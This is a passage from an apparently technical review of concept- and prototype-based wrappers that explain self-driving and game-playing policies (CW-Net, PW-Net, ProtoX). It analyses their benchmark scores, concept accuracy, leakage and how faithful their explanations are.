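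The disadvantage is that a displayed concept may have no influence on the car. Suppose one entry of the latent representation tracks parked vehicles and has a weight of zero in the reward layer. Whenever the car stopped beside a parked van for a reason unrelated to the van, the classifier could still use that entry to correctly output "close to another vehicle".

Kenny and colleagues used both versions on the road. According to a footnote in the preprint, the parallel variant was running in the first of their three incidents, in which the car stopped near parked vehicles. In an account of the tests for Motional, Tomov describes the explanations in general as "directly determining driving behavior", which is true of CW-Net proper but not of the parallel variant.

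### Driving scores with and without the wrapper

Before the road tests, Kenny and colleagues compared CW-Net with the black-box planner on nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners. The benchmark's original paper, *NuPlan* (2021), describes 1,500 hours of recorded driving from four cities and a closed-loop test. In an open-loop test, a program compares each planned trajectory with what the human driver did, then returns the car to the human's path. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows its own plan and continues from wherever it ends up. Tomov and colleagues explain that small errors can then build up until the car is in situations unlike any in its training data. This makes the closed-loop test demanding for a wrapper that has only learned to copy choices.

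In their preprint, Kenny and colleagues report that CW-Net's scores differed from the black-box planner's by less than 1% on every metric. Two of the 21 differences are actually slightly larger than 1%, both in CW-Net's favour. The black-box planner was itself competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, although it did slightly worse when starting from a standstill.

In the preprint, the difference of less than 1% is between CW-Net and the planner inside it. Tomov instead describes it as the result of comparing CW-Net with "top autonomous driving algorithms". The preprint's comparison is more relevant for a wrapper, but it does not show that CW-Net drives within 1% of the best planners available.

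Nearly equal average scores also don't show that the two planners choose the same trajectories, just as PW-Net's similar reward in Pong didn't show that its actions were identical. The planners can still behave differently in a few scenes, and those are the scenes that would interest an engineer investigating an odd stop. With CW-Net proper, this is a reason to run the wrapped planner in the car while looking for the cause of its behaviour.

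### How often the concepts are right

Kenny and colleagues also tested the classifier on labelled scenes held out of training. The preprint reports a mean accuracy of 54%, a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31.

Recall is the share of real cases that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. For example, if the vehicle is close to another one in 62 of 1,000 scenes, the proportion in Phan-Minh and colleagues' data, a classifier with the average recall of 77% would find 48 of those scenes and miss 14. At the average precision of 23%, it would also make about 160 false reports, so more than three quarters of its reports would be wrong.

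Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor measure when a concept is rare. A classifier that never predicted "close" would be right in 93.8% of these scenes but useless. Even so, an accuracy of 54% is low, because always giving the more common answer for the four tags whose frequencies appear above would be right about 85% of the time on average. The comparison is rough, since the held-out scenes may have a different mix of tags, but the classifier clearly predicts concepts far more often than they occur. A focal loss can encourage this because it puts so much weight on the unusual cases.

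F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The average precision and recall would give an F1 of 0.35. The reported 0.31 is probably lower because it averages the F1 scores of separate concepts, which vary widely. For example, F1 is 0.82 for "slow" and about zero for "close to cyclist".

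This contrast makes sense given the planner's inputs. DriveIRL's input includes the car's own speed, and if this planner's does too, "slow" should be easy to read from the latent representation. For cyclists, Kenny and colleagues suggest in one place that there may have been too few training scenes, or that the focal loss did not work as intended. Elsewhere, discussing a road test in which the planner ignored a cyclist, they attribute the failure to a lack of suitable input features for cyclists. The difference matters because the encoder is frozen. More labelled scenes would help the classifier find information about cyclists that the encoder already captures, but they could not add information that the encoder lacks.

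A driver who sees 1% for "close to cyclist" faces the same uncertainty. There may be no cyclist, the planner may have no information about the cyclist, or the classifier may be unable to extract information that is there. The driver can rule out the first by looking through the windscreen, but it takes an engineer to tell the other two apart. The concept's F1 of about zero on the held-out test was already a reason not to put it on a dashboard without a note that a low reading means very little.

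The preprint's figures do not support MIT News's claim that the large training set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings, at least for the vocabulary as a whole. The classifier in the *Nature* version may be better. The figures also depend on the threshold the researchers chose for counting a concept as present. The driver sees a percentage instead, and a reading of 95% may well be more reliable than one of 55%.

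The car drives as well as before even though the reward layer receives only the concept values, which agree poorly with the labels. Good driving must therefore depend on something in these values other than whether they describe the scene correctly, probably the small differences between trajectories.

### Names instead of pictures

PW-Net would have been awkward to use in this car. The planner works from lists of objects, so someone would have to draw each stored scene before a driver could recognise it. A driver approaching a junction has no time to compare diagrams, but can read "Approaching stopped vehicle, 90%" in a second.

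A classifier trained on thousands of scenes with the same label also has more chance to learn what they have in common than a wrapper that relies on a single stored scene of a bend. Kenny and colleagues expect this to make the method more robust. They add that engineers can use the concepts to see which part of the training data is influencing the car at a given moment. If a car keeps stopping while "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, they can look at the scenes with that label.

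Named concepts can also be checked for errors, which is an advantage. Researchers can compare a report of a stopped vehicle with a label and count the errors, as the preprint does. They can't test a similarity score of 0.81 to a picture of a bend in this way, because there is no correct value to compare it with. CW-Net's results on concepts are weak partly because its concept reports can be checked.

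A concept's name does not show the evidence for applying it. Kenny and colleagues concede that CW-Net can explain that the car is stopping because the scene resembles those labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", but not why the scenes count as similar. PW-Net does not fully explain the similarity either, because its projections are hard to read, but it shows the user a particular scene. Someone who saw a stored picture of a lorry parked at the kerb might notice the same kerb ahead and guess what had gone wrong.

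The link from explanation to action is also weaker than in PW-Net. PW-Net's hand-set weights ensure that a strong match with the brake example always pushes towards braking, but nobody assigns CW-Net's concepts to actions. Training finds the new reward layer's weights together with the classifier, and the two losses don't require "approaching stopped vehicle" to favour trajectories that slow down. Kenny and colleagues had to establish that connection by comparing the concept's value with the car's speed across their tests.

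They suggest that future systems could reason with both prototypes and concepts, as people use both examples and rules. A display could then name the stopped vehicle and show the recorded scene most like the current one. The name would give the driver a quick answer, and an engineer who doubted that answer could start by examining the recorded scene.

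## What the design guarantees and what it leaves hidden

Most explanations of a neural network come from a separate calculation, so someone has to show that the two agree. A wrapped policy avoids this problem in its last step, which computes the action from the similarity scores or concept values alone. This is why CW-Net is called causally faithful. Kenny and colleagues contrast it with post-hoc methods, whose design does not guarantee that they match the model's decision process. Tomov draws the same contrast with systems that describe their driving in ordinary language, since those descriptions are understandable but may be inaccurate.

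A short rule expresses the guarantee. Suppose something in the scene changes while the candidate trajectories stay the same. If *c*<sub>i</sub> are the candidates' concept values before the change and *c̃*<sub>i</sub> are the values after it, then

$$c_i = \tilde c_i \ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{the planner chooses the same trajectory}$$

A cyclist or a fault in the map can therefore affect the choice among these trajectories only by changing at least one concept value. This holds even on roads the engineers never tested, because it depends on how they connected the network, not on what the network learned. Saliency maps and written rationales provide no comparable guarantee.

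However, the rule applies to the whole list of concepts and does not guarantee that any particular one mattered. For example, the dashboard would show a percentage for "intersection" even if the reward layer had learned to ignore it. The design therefore does not fully support Tomov's statement that a braking car brakes because "a given concept triggered it". PW-Net, whose weights are set by hand, comes closer to supporting that kind of claim. The rule also covers only the planner, and in the road test with a cyclist, a separate safety system stopped the car.

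### The original policy may have had other reasons

The guarantee covers only the wrapped policy, which can make the same choices as the policy it imitates for different reasons. Suppose a black-box planner brakes whenever the time to a collision falls below three seconds, while its wrapped copy brakes whenever "approaching stopped vehicle" is high. If nearly every such moment in the recordings involves a stopped vehicle, the two will brake together. Even if they agreed throughout the recordings, they could still behave differently in other situations, such as approaching a slow lorry that is still moving.

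This matters little while the wrapped policy drives the car. But if an engineer uses the wrapper to diagnose a fault and then removes the wrapper, the diagnosis applies to the copy rather than to the original policy.

Some findings apply to both policies because they share the same frozen encoder. If two scenes produce identical latent representations for every candidate, neither policy can treat them differently. Evidence that the encoder lacks some information therefore applies to both, but a stated reason for braking applies only to the wrapped policy.

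In *Nature*, Kenny and colleagues defend the parallel version of CW-Net, in which the black-box policy still drives, by saying there is "ample evidence" that such explanations are often capable. The work they cite, Marks and colleagues' *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), tests language models, not concept displays for a motion planner.

### When the network and a person disagree about likeness

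A wrapper shows what a situation resembles but not why, because everything before the named quantities remains opaque. In Motional's planner, the opaque part includes a concept classifier with several layers and a scene encoder pretrained to predict how road users will move.

With prototypes, people tend to fill this gap themselves. Someone who sees the current bend next to a stored bend will naturally assume that the network matched the two because of their visible resemblance. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, the image classifier from which PW-Net takes its similarity formula. They argue that people can follow the classifier's reasoning only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They then looked for failures in both directions.

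For the first experiment, they trained three ProtoPNets to recognise bird species, each with a different standard image network as its encoder. They took a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that the network had matched in a sensible place, such as a stored bird's head matched to the head in the photograph. In 40 small steps, an algorithm then altered the photograph's pixels to make the prototype more similar to another part of the photograph, such as the stomach, and less similar to the head. No colour value could change by more than 8/255, about 3% of the full range, which is too little for people to notice.

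In the altered photographs, the network matched the head prototype to the stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. These scores reached 4 or more, which Hoffmann and colleagues regard as very high. The network still classified every altered photograph correctly, but its explanation no longer made sense.

In the second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the species at random and compressed their training images as JPEG files at 20% quality. This imitates a dataset assembled from different sources, where such differences can arise without anyone tampering with the images. They then gave the trained network a compressed test photograph of one of these species, noted the score of the best-matching prototype, and repeated the test with the uncompressed original. The score fell sharply, although the two versions looked alike to a person. Accuracy fell too, which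 suggests that the network had learned to use traces of compression to recognise species. A user could not have discovered this by looking at the matching pictures.

The paper illustrates each experiment mainly with individual examples, so it shows that these mismatches occur but not how common they are. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

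These results weaken Vamshi and Yang's argument that their prototypes are "semantically faithful" because each is a real recorded situation. The prototypes in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks also came from real images, since training ended by moving each prototype to the nearest patch of a training image. A real picture helps a person recognise the example, but the network may still compare it with the current scene using features the person does not notice.

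PW-Net's measure of similarity is even less likely to match human judgement. ProtoPNet's training encourages images of the same class to cluster in latent space, whereas PW-Net's projections are trained only to reproduce actions. If an open straight and the exit from a gentle bend require the same accelerator value, training will tend to place them at the same distance from the "accelerate" example, however different they look. CW-Net's planner receives no camera images, so compression artifacts could affect it only through the perception system. But a consistent error in that system, such as a small shift in the positions of parked vehicles, could have a similar effect.

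A newer study examines whether the picture of a prototype matches the prototype's role in the decision. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) uses networks that learn prototypes of handwritten digits and draw them with a decoder. One experiment is designed to show that a network can classify accurately and produce pictures consistent with a 0 while its internal workings correspond more closely to a 1. The paper also proposes a score for how decisively a prototype votes for one class:

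$$\tilde H = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log K}$$

Here *K* is the number of classes, *p* is the list of the prototype's vote shares and *H* is their entropy, which is highest when the votes are evenly divided. A prototype that votes for only one class scores 1, and one that splits its votes evenly scores 0. With two classes, a 90–10 split scores 0.53. A prototype that looks like the digit 0 but votes only for the digit 1 would also score 1, so the measure cannot detect a misleading picture. PW-Net avoids this problem because its pictures are stored observations rather than images generated by a decoder, and people set the weights that connect them to actions.

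### Information under another name

A comparison with a more open design shows that concept leakage is hard to avoid in CW-Net. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained policies for teams of robots that play tag. The policies predict concepts, such as which opponent to pursue and whether that opponent is within range, and then use them to choose an action. In the "soft" version, but not the "hard" one, a residual layer also passes unnamed information to the final layers. Zabounidis and colleagues expect a larger residual to make a policy less interpretable, because the policy can then rely less on its concepts.

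By this definition CW-Net is hard, but its concepts are much less detailed than those of the hard tag policies, which include the relative position and orientation of every opponent. CW-Net's first list has three steering concepts, two speed concepts and three others. If the network had to choose one steering concept and one speed concept and give a yes or no for each of the others, it could produce only 3 × 2 × 2³ = 48 combinations for its 146 candidate trajectories. The planner can tell all 146 trajectories apart only because the concept values are continuous, so small differences in value carry additional information.

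Some of that information may not appear on the dashboard at all. In Kenny and colleagues' formula, the reward layer receives the logits, while the driver sees percentages calculated from them. For the steering concepts in the first list, the training uses the softmax function:

$$\text{share}_j = \frac{e^{c_j}}{\sum_k e^{c_k}}$$

Adding the same number to all three logits multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the percentages do not change. Suppose the logits for straight, left and right are 4, 1 and 0 for one trajectory and 7, 4 and 3 for another. The display would show about 94%, 5% and 2% for both. But the logits sum to 5 for the first and 14 for the second, and the reward layer could use that difference to choose between the trajectories.

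If the software follows the printed formula, a large enough classifier could put the black-box planner's entire reward into this shared offset. The concept percentages could then match the labels for every trajectory while the car chose exactly as the black-box planner would, so both training losses would be low. The concept values would be causally faithful in the strict sense, but the displayed steering percentages would not affect the choice. The published driving scores and concept accuracies cannot be used to tell whether training found a solution of this kind. Engineers could prevent this particular problem by giving the reward layer the percentages instead of the logits.

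The second concept list treats each concept separately, so it has no shared offset. Differences between very high or very low logits can still be hard to see, because the sigmoid function turns a logit of 6 into 99.8% and a logit of 8 into 99.97%, and a display in whole numbers would show both as 100%.

The reward layer's form also affects how much leakage matters. In CW-Net it is a multi-layer perceptron. A single linear layer would give each concept one fixed weight, so a rise of 0.02 in its value would always have the same effect on the reward. A network with several layers can respond to a narrow range of values. With the ReLU function, three units are enough to build

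$$f(c) = 100\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.60) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.62) + \mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.64)]$$

A nonlinear layer could add 2 to the reward when a concept's value is 0.62, but nothing when it is below 0.60 or above 0.64. A driver would see little difference between 62% and 64% for "close to another vehicle", although the difference could change which manoeuvre the policy chooses. The effect of one concept can also depend on the others, so a high value might favour braking in one scene and accelerating in another. Leakage is possible with a linear layer too, since a large weight can magnify a small difference, but people could at least inspect the weight.

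To measure leakage, engineers could round the concept values before they reach the reward layer and see how much worse the driving gets. They could also train a separate model to predict a quantity that is not among the concepts, such as the distance to the stop line, from the concept values. If its predictions were more accurate than the true labels alone would allow, the values must contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

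### Reasons that nobody listed

Human experts usually define a bottleneck model's concepts in advance, as MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) notes. If they leave out a concept that matters to the policy, the wrapper either fails to reproduce the policy's behaviour or reproduces it through the values of other concepts, which is called leakage. Leakage makes the explanation misleading, because the display shows listed concepts in place of the missing one.

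The first of CW-Net's two vocabularies has no concept for pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights or stop signs. If a car using it slowed for a pedestrian, it could show "slow" and perhaps "intersection", but not the pedestrian as the reason. The second vocabulary includes those four concepts but leaves out "close to another vehicle" and "approaching stopped vehicle".

Even a listed concept may be less specific than its name suggests. "Traffic light" means that the car is near one, whatever its colour. "Close" means that another vehicle is within three metres, whether parked beside the car or moving ahead of it. "Fast" means any speed above two metres per second (about 7 km/h). These definitions are precise enough for labelling data, but a driver who sees only the names would probably assume narrower meanings.

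Kenny and colleagues suggest using more concepts, perhaps discovered without labels to avoid annotation. Somebody would still have to work out what each concept meant before a driver could use it, and a mistake would put the wrong name on the dashboard.

A longer list would not necessarily reveal the policy's goal. Suppose a racing car moves right before a left-hand bend to take it faster. PW-Net might show a strong match with the "right turn" prototype, which would correctly explain the steering at that moment but would not tell a passenger that the car was preparing to turn left. CW-Net's dashboard shows the driver the car's planned trajectory for the next few seconds, but the concepts still describe the kind of scene, not why this trajectory is better than another.

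Concepts can describe a policy's purposes if someone can label those purposes. In the tag game, the "target" concept identifies the opponent that a robot should pursue, which is close to stating the robot's immediate goal. Zabounidis and colleagues had a source of correct concept values for every observation. If a policy developed its own strategy, people would have to discover that strategy before they could label it.

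### What a low reading can mean

A network may not separate the concepts people care about. Kenny and colleagues expect better-trained and more sophisticated networks to separate many concepts naturally, so they think this problem will be unlikely in most companies' flagship models. The research they cite is mainly about language models. It gives some reason for optimism about large networks in general, but even a very good encoder cannot represent something that its inputs leave out.

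They also argue that concepts with low accuracy are often particularly useful. For example, if the network cannot distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, this may explain why the car fails to stop. The cyclist test seems to support them, since the concept's accuracy stayed low and the planner had no cyclist inputs. But only a later analysis of the planner established that those inputs were missing.

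Whether a low reading is informative depends on how well the classifier works when the information is available. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that the planner ignores cyclists. A cyclist is plainly visible ahead, and the classifier gives the concept a reading of 1%. The table gives invented probabilities for a weak classifier and a strong one.

| Classifier | Chance of a low reading if the planner ignores cyclists | Chance of a low reading if it takes them into account | Chance that it ignores them, after a low reading |
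|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99% | 95% | 21% |
| Strong | 99% | 10% | 71% |

A low reading from the weak classifier barely changes the engineer's opinion, because the value would probably have been low in either case. The same reading from the strong classifier is good evidence of a problem. CW-Net's cyclist concept had an F1 score near zero, so it resembles the weak classifier. The driver was right to be cautious in that test, but the low reading alone did not justify concluding that the planner ignored cyclists.

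An engineer can learn more from poor accuracy across thousands of labelled scenes than a driver can from one reading. To find the cause, the engineer could train the same kind of classifier directly on the planner's inputs. If this classifier recognised cyclists but the one trained on the latent representation did not, the encoder had probably discarded the information. If both failed, that would suggest missing inputs or inadequate labels.

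The guarantee makes a stronger test possible in CW-Net proper. If adding a cyclist to a scene leaves every concept logit unchanged for every candidate, the wrapped planner cannot take the cyclist into account when it chooses among them, whether the encoder or the classifier is at fault. The engineer has to check the logits of all the concepts, because the cyclist might have no effect on "close to cyclist" but change the choice by raising "pedestrian" or "slow". In the parallel version, unchanged logits would not show that the planner ignores the cyclist, since the original reward layer could still use information that the classifier missed.

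### Changing a concept by hand

An intervention test changes one supposed cause, keeps everything else fixed and observes whether the action changes. Zabounidis and colleagues built this possibility into their policies. A person can overwrite the predicted concept values *v̂* with corrected values *v̄*, and the final part of the network, *π*<sub>2</sub>, then computes the action from

$$\pi_2(\bar v,\ r(x))$$

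where *r*(*x*) is the output of the residual layer, if there is one. Suppose a robot fails to tag an opponent because it wrongly predicts that the opponent is out of range. If changing only the "range" value makes the robot try to tag, that value was a cause of its failure to act. If nothing changes, the explanation "out of range" was at least incomplete.

Zabounidis and colleagues trained their policies in simulation for 10 million steps and then ran them on four real robots without further training. The real robots accelerated and responded to controls differently from the simulated ones. Tagged robots also disappeared at once in the simulation, whereas the real ones had to drive away and could briefly get in the way. Such differences can cause wrong concept predictions, and Zabounidis and colleagues report that overwriting these predictions reduced the resulting errors. This is direct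 evidence that the concept values influence their policies' actions. It does not show that CW-Net's concepts have the effects their names suggest, because CW-Net's reward layer learned from different data and a much coarser vocabulary.

The test is more complicated to apply to CW-Net because each candidate trajectory has its own concept values. The earlier invented example shows what can go wrong. It compares gentle braking with keeping speed, using weights of 3 for "approaching stopped vehicle" and −2 for "close to another vehicle".

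| Intervention | Reward for braking | Reward for keeping speed | Lead for braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.30 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| "Approaching stopped vehicle" set to 0 for both | −0.40 | −1.40 | 1.00 |
| "Close to another vehicle" set to 0 for both | 2.70 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| Both set to 0 for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The car brakes in each of the first three rows. An engineer who changed one concept at a time and looked only at the action would conclude that neither concept mattered, although together they account for the whole decision. Recording the change in the lead avoids this mistake. With a multi-layer reward network, the effects might not simply add up, so the engineer would need to test combinations of concepts.

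Leakage also makes the results harder to interpret. If the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" also encodes the distance to the kerb, setting it to zero removes both. The car might then change its trajectory because the kerb information is missing, and the engineer would wrongly attribute the change to the stopped vehicle. An artificial value may also create a combination that never occurred in training, for which the reward layer's output means little. One precaution is to copy values from a similar real scene instead of inventing them.

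Overwriting one concept in CW-Net leaves the others unchanged, because its classifier produces them all side by side. If an engineer changes "approaching stopped vehicle" but not "slow", the two may no longer be consistent. *Causal Concept Graph Models* (2024) presents a design that makes the causal structure of a model's decisions explicit and lets people correct mispredicted intermediate steps. In such a structure, correcting one concept can also update the concepts that depend on it.

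Kenny and colleagues' road tests instead changed the scene, for example by removing a traffic cone. Such a test covers every step from the road to the car's action, and it can rule out a driver's mistaken explanation. It cannot isolate the effect of one concept value on the action, because a change on the road may alter several values at once. To show that the concept value for a stopped vehicle caused the braking, an engineer would also have to change that value while keeping the scene the same. Researchers outside the project cannot run this second test on the car's planner because Kenny and colleagues have not released its weights, citing intellectual property restrictions.

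## Experiments in simulated tasks: performance and the choice of prototypes

In a simulator, researchers can run the same policy hundreds of times with and without its wrapper, and most of the black-box policies in these experiments are free to download. Outsiders can therefore check whether a wrapped policy performs as well as the original and whether the choice of examples matters. Nearly all the published results are average rewards, which are much better for comparing performance than for judging the effect of the examples.

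### PW-Net in its four original tasks

Kenny and colleagues tested PW-Net on Car Racing, Pong, Bipedal Walker, in which a two-legged robot has to walk, and Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently. They concluded that adding the wrapper to a black-box policy does not worsen its performance.

For the two image-based tasks, Vamshi and Yang reprint PW-Net's original rewards, 220.72 in Car Racing and 10.72 in Pong. When they reran the black-box policies, they got 219.56 and 12.07. Wrapping the policies in PW-Net therefore did not lower the reward in Car Racing. In Pong, where the reward is the agent's points minus its opponent's, PW-Net's lead was 1.35 points, or 11%, smaller than the black-box policy's. They retrained PW-Net for the other two tasks. It scored 308.27 in Bipedal Walker, against 312.32 for the black-box policy, and 216.38 in Lunar Lander, against 214.75. Kenny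 and colleagues' conclusion holds well in three of the four tasks and only roughly in Pong.

Borzillo and colleagues also found nearly equal results in Car Racing, with 218.57 for PW-Net and 218.41 for the black-box policy. Their Pong figure for PW-Net is identical to the one Vamshi and Yang reprint, including the margin of error. The two papers probably took it from the same source, so it does not count as a second measurement.

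### Letting an algorithm choose the examples

Vamshi and Yang wanted to replace the survey that supplied PW-Net's prototypes with an automatic search. The search uses only the recorded latent representations and actions, and it finishes before the wrapper's training begins.

Every recorded situation first gets one action label. In Pong, the label is the action itself. In tasks with continuous outputs, it is the output with the largest magnitude, so a walker's actions (0.3, −0.8, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) both get the label for the second motor. With one prototype per label and scores that are never negative, PW-Net's formula can drive each motor in only one direction. A walking robot presumably needs both directions, so the experiments probably included a step that the paper leaves out.

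A small network then maps each latent representation to a list of 50 numbers. Two losses shape this map, and one of them concerns geometry. Recorded situations do not fill the latent space evenly. Successive moments in one bend, for instance, form something like a curved thread. Vamshi and Yang approximate such shapes with small flat patches. They pick an anchor situation at random, collect its nearest neighbours and fit a three-dimensional patch to them. They then try further neighbours one at a time, keeping each one only if the patch still reproduces all its members to a quality of at least 90%. The similarity of two situations depends on the distance *o* from one of them to the other's patch and the distance *p* along that patch:

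$$s' = \frac{1}{(1+o^2)^{N_\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{(1+p)^{N_\beta}}$$

With *N*<sub>α</sub> = 4 and *N*<sub>β</sub> = 0.5, which Vamshi and Yang use in their tests of these settings, a situation one unit away along the patch has a similarity of 0.71, and a situation one unit off the patch has a similarity of 0.06. The loss trains the network to place the first about 0.59 from the anchor and the second about 1.88, although both started at the same distance. This keeps moments from one bend together and moves a moment from a different kind of situation away.

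The other loss groups situations by action. Each action has a movable point, called a proxy, and training should pull situations with that action towards it and push the rest away. The printed formula does the opposite. For one situation with the right action, at distance *d* from its proxy, the loss is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-\alpha(d-\epsilon)}\right)$$

With *α* = 10 and *ε* = 0.1, this formula gives 1.31 when the situation is exactly at its proxy and almost zero at a distance of 1, so minimizing it would push the two apart. Vamshi and Yang adapted it from a formula that used similarity instead of distance. They probably forgot to reverse the signs in the text, but if the code has the same error, the search would find different prototypes.

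The recorded situation nearest to each action's proxy becomes that action's prototype. The search takes about seven hours on one graphics processor, or two hours with parallel computation. PW-Net training then proceeds as usual, with the prototypes fixed.

The table gives the mean rewards. In Acrobot, the agent must swing the tip of a two-part pendulum upwards, and scores are negative because each step subtracts a point.

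| Task | Vamshi and Yang's prototypes | PW-Net | Black-box policy | Jointly learned prototypes (PW-Net\*) | k-means centres | Decision tree (VIPER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 220.91 ± 0.85 | 220.72 ± 0.34 (copied) | 219.56 ± 0.85 | −10.23 | −1.56 | Not applicable |
| Pong | 14.96 ± 0.45 | 10.72 ± 0.26 (copied) | 12.07 ± 0.39 | 8.64 | −19.47 | Not applicable |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.10 ± 0.17 | 308.27 ± 3.41 | 312.32 ± 0.21 | 197.85 | −105.68 | −92.36 |
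| Lunar Lander | 218.01 ± 1.47 | 216.38 ± 1.69 | 214.75 ± 1.08 | 131.01 | −423.41 | −423.22 |
| Acrobot | −83.12 ± 2.39 | −84.67 ± 2.42 | −85.54 ± 3.37 | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Humanoid Standup | 75,112.60 ± 840.25 | 74,980.37 ± 816.84 | 74,930.50 ± 837.61 | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The automatic prototypes at least match the black-box policy in every task and clearly beat it in Pong, by 2.89 points. This comparison is reasonable because Vamshi and Yang ran both policies. The larger gap in Pong, between their method and PW-Net, is less informative because the PW-Net results were copied from an earlier paper. Vamshi and Yang write that all the methods shared the same training procedure and random seeds, but that cannot be true of the copied results.

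In Humanoid Standup, the differences between the three policies are far smaller than the margins of error. The table also has no score for a body that lies on the ground, so it is hard to judge how good 75,000 is.

For Humanoid Standup and Acrobot, class means (or canonical actions) replaced PW-Net's hand-picked prototypes. In Humanoid Standup, the reward with this simple substitute was within 0.2% of the reward with Vamshi and Yang's method. They had justified their search for prototypes partly by arguing that class means are often "statistically central but semantically uninformative". The rewards show no disadvantage from the substitute, though a person looking at the examples might well agree that they are uninformative.

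### Why the other baselines did so badly

The comparison in the table is not controlled well enough to show that a poor choice of prototypes ruins a policy, despite the low scores.

PW-Net\* learns its prototypes while it learns to act. Borzillo and colleagues also tested a baseline under this name, but theirs scored 112.05 in Car Racing, not −10.23. As they describe it, PW-Net\* also differs from PW-Net by using one projection for all prototypes, training the final weights instead of having people set them, and replacing the learned prototypes with real situations only after training. Any of these differences could lower the reward. They also tried a variant that makes the replacement repeatedly during training, so that the rest of the network can adjust. This reduced the mean squared error between the network's actions and the black-box policy's from 343.80 to 2.88, but the reward barely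 changed, at 111.97.

The k-means baseline groups the situations for each action into clusters and uses the cluster centres as prototypes. With one cluster per action, the centre is the class mean. Vamshi and Yang omit k-means from the results for Humanoid Standup and Acrobot because it produced no meaningful policy in early trials. If PW-Net used class means in those tasks, then nearly the same prototypes worked in PW-Net but failed in the k-means baseline, so the two methods must differ in something besides their prototypes. Perhaps the baseline has no trained projections.

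VIPER trains a decision tree, without prototypes, to imitate the black-box policy. The tree applies a series of tests to measured quantities, such as whether the lander's tilt exceeds some value. Such tests make little sense for single pixels, so the table has no VIPER scores for the two image tasks. VIPER's poor results in Bipedal Walker and Lunar Lander show that a policy can be explained in an understandable form and still not work.

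### Prototypes that several actions share

Borzillo and colleagues' Shared-PW-Net avoids both the survey and the collapse. Each action has two or three slots to fill from a shared pool of trainable prototypes. At first, each slot holds a mixture of prototypes. Training divides the slot's preferences for the prototypes by a "temperature" before turning them into shares of the mixture (it also adds random noise, which the following example ignores). If the preferences for three prototypes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares are 39%, 32% and 29% at a temperature of 1, and 84%, 11% and 4% at 0.1. By the end the temperature is 0.001, and each slot effectively holds one prototype. A penalty discourages an action from filling two slots with the same prototype, but different actions may share one. After the first ten passes through the data, training moves every prototype to the nearest real situation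 on every second pass.

The table compares the results over 15 random seeds. Borzillo and colleagues used squared error in Car Racing and the share of identical actions in Pong to measure how closely each wrapped policy copied the original.

| Policy | Car Racing reward | Car Racing error | Pong reward | Pong agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-PW-Net | 219.35 | 0.44 | 13.03 | 88.08% |
| PW-Net | 218.57 | 0.06 | 10.72 | 88.93% |
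| Black-box policy | 218.41 | – | 11.94 | – |

Shared-PW-Net therefore performs as well as PW-Net without needing hand-picked examples, although in Car Racing it copies the original much less exactly. In the version with six prototypes, two of the three assigned to braking are also used for steering right. Borzillo and colleagues reasonably take this to mean that the car slows as it approaches a curve.

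### An imitator that learns scenarios

*ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) explains an agent by learning to predict its actions from prototypes, using recordings of its play. The system has its own encoder and uses no part of the agent's network, so it is an imitator rather than a wrapper around the agent.

ProtoX's encoder first learns which game screens look alike. Training compares each screen with three others: one from almost the same moment with the same action, one from almost the same moment with a different action, and one from much earlier or later. The encoder learns to place the first close to the original screen and the other two farther away. This captures visual similarity, but an agent may act the same way in scenes that look quite different. In Super Mario Bros., for example, a hole in the ground and a green pipe both require a jump. Ragodos and colleagues therefore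 add a layer that can bring such scenes together, with a penalty for changing distances too much. They call the resulting groups scenarios, and each prototype represents one.

ProtoX starts training with far more prototypes than the game needs, then merges duplicates. In one Mario level, this reduced 350 prototypes to 17. The paper measures success by ProtoX's agreement with the agent on 10,000 recorded screens and does not report ProtoX's rewards.

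| Game | ProtoX, all screens | ProtoX, when the action changes | VIPER, all screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 84% | 45% |
| Seaquest | 96% | 87% | 31% |
| Mario, level 1-1 | 93% | 94% | – |
| Mario, level 8-3 | 95% | 89% | – |

The middle column is the most useful because game agents often repeat an action for many screens in a row. If the action changed on 10 screens out of 100, a program that always repeated the agent's last action would agree with it 90% of the time and miss every change. ProtoX's results at the changes show that it learned much more than to repeat the last action, although it was less accurate there in three of the four games. VIPER did poorly even with hand-extracted features, such as positions, and a tree of thousands of nodes.

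Ragodos and colleagues also describe a failure in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots at enemies. The expert agent fires before the enemies enter the screen, so some of ProtoX's prototypes show it firing at nothing. Someone who knows the game might guess the reason, but the picture does not show it. PW-Net could have the same problem whenever a policy acts on something that is about to happen, because a stored situation shows only what was present when the policy acted.

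Another of their tests shows the risk of explaining an agent through an imitator. They trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always runs into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the fatal moment to an open stretch at the start of the level, and a map of the important pixels highlighted only the sky. Ragodos and colleagues concluded that the agent looks only at the sky, but the map describes ProtoX's similarity score, not the agent's network. If an agent runs right whatever is on the screen, an imitator can predict its action from any part of the picture, including the sky.

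### Prototypes from the beginning

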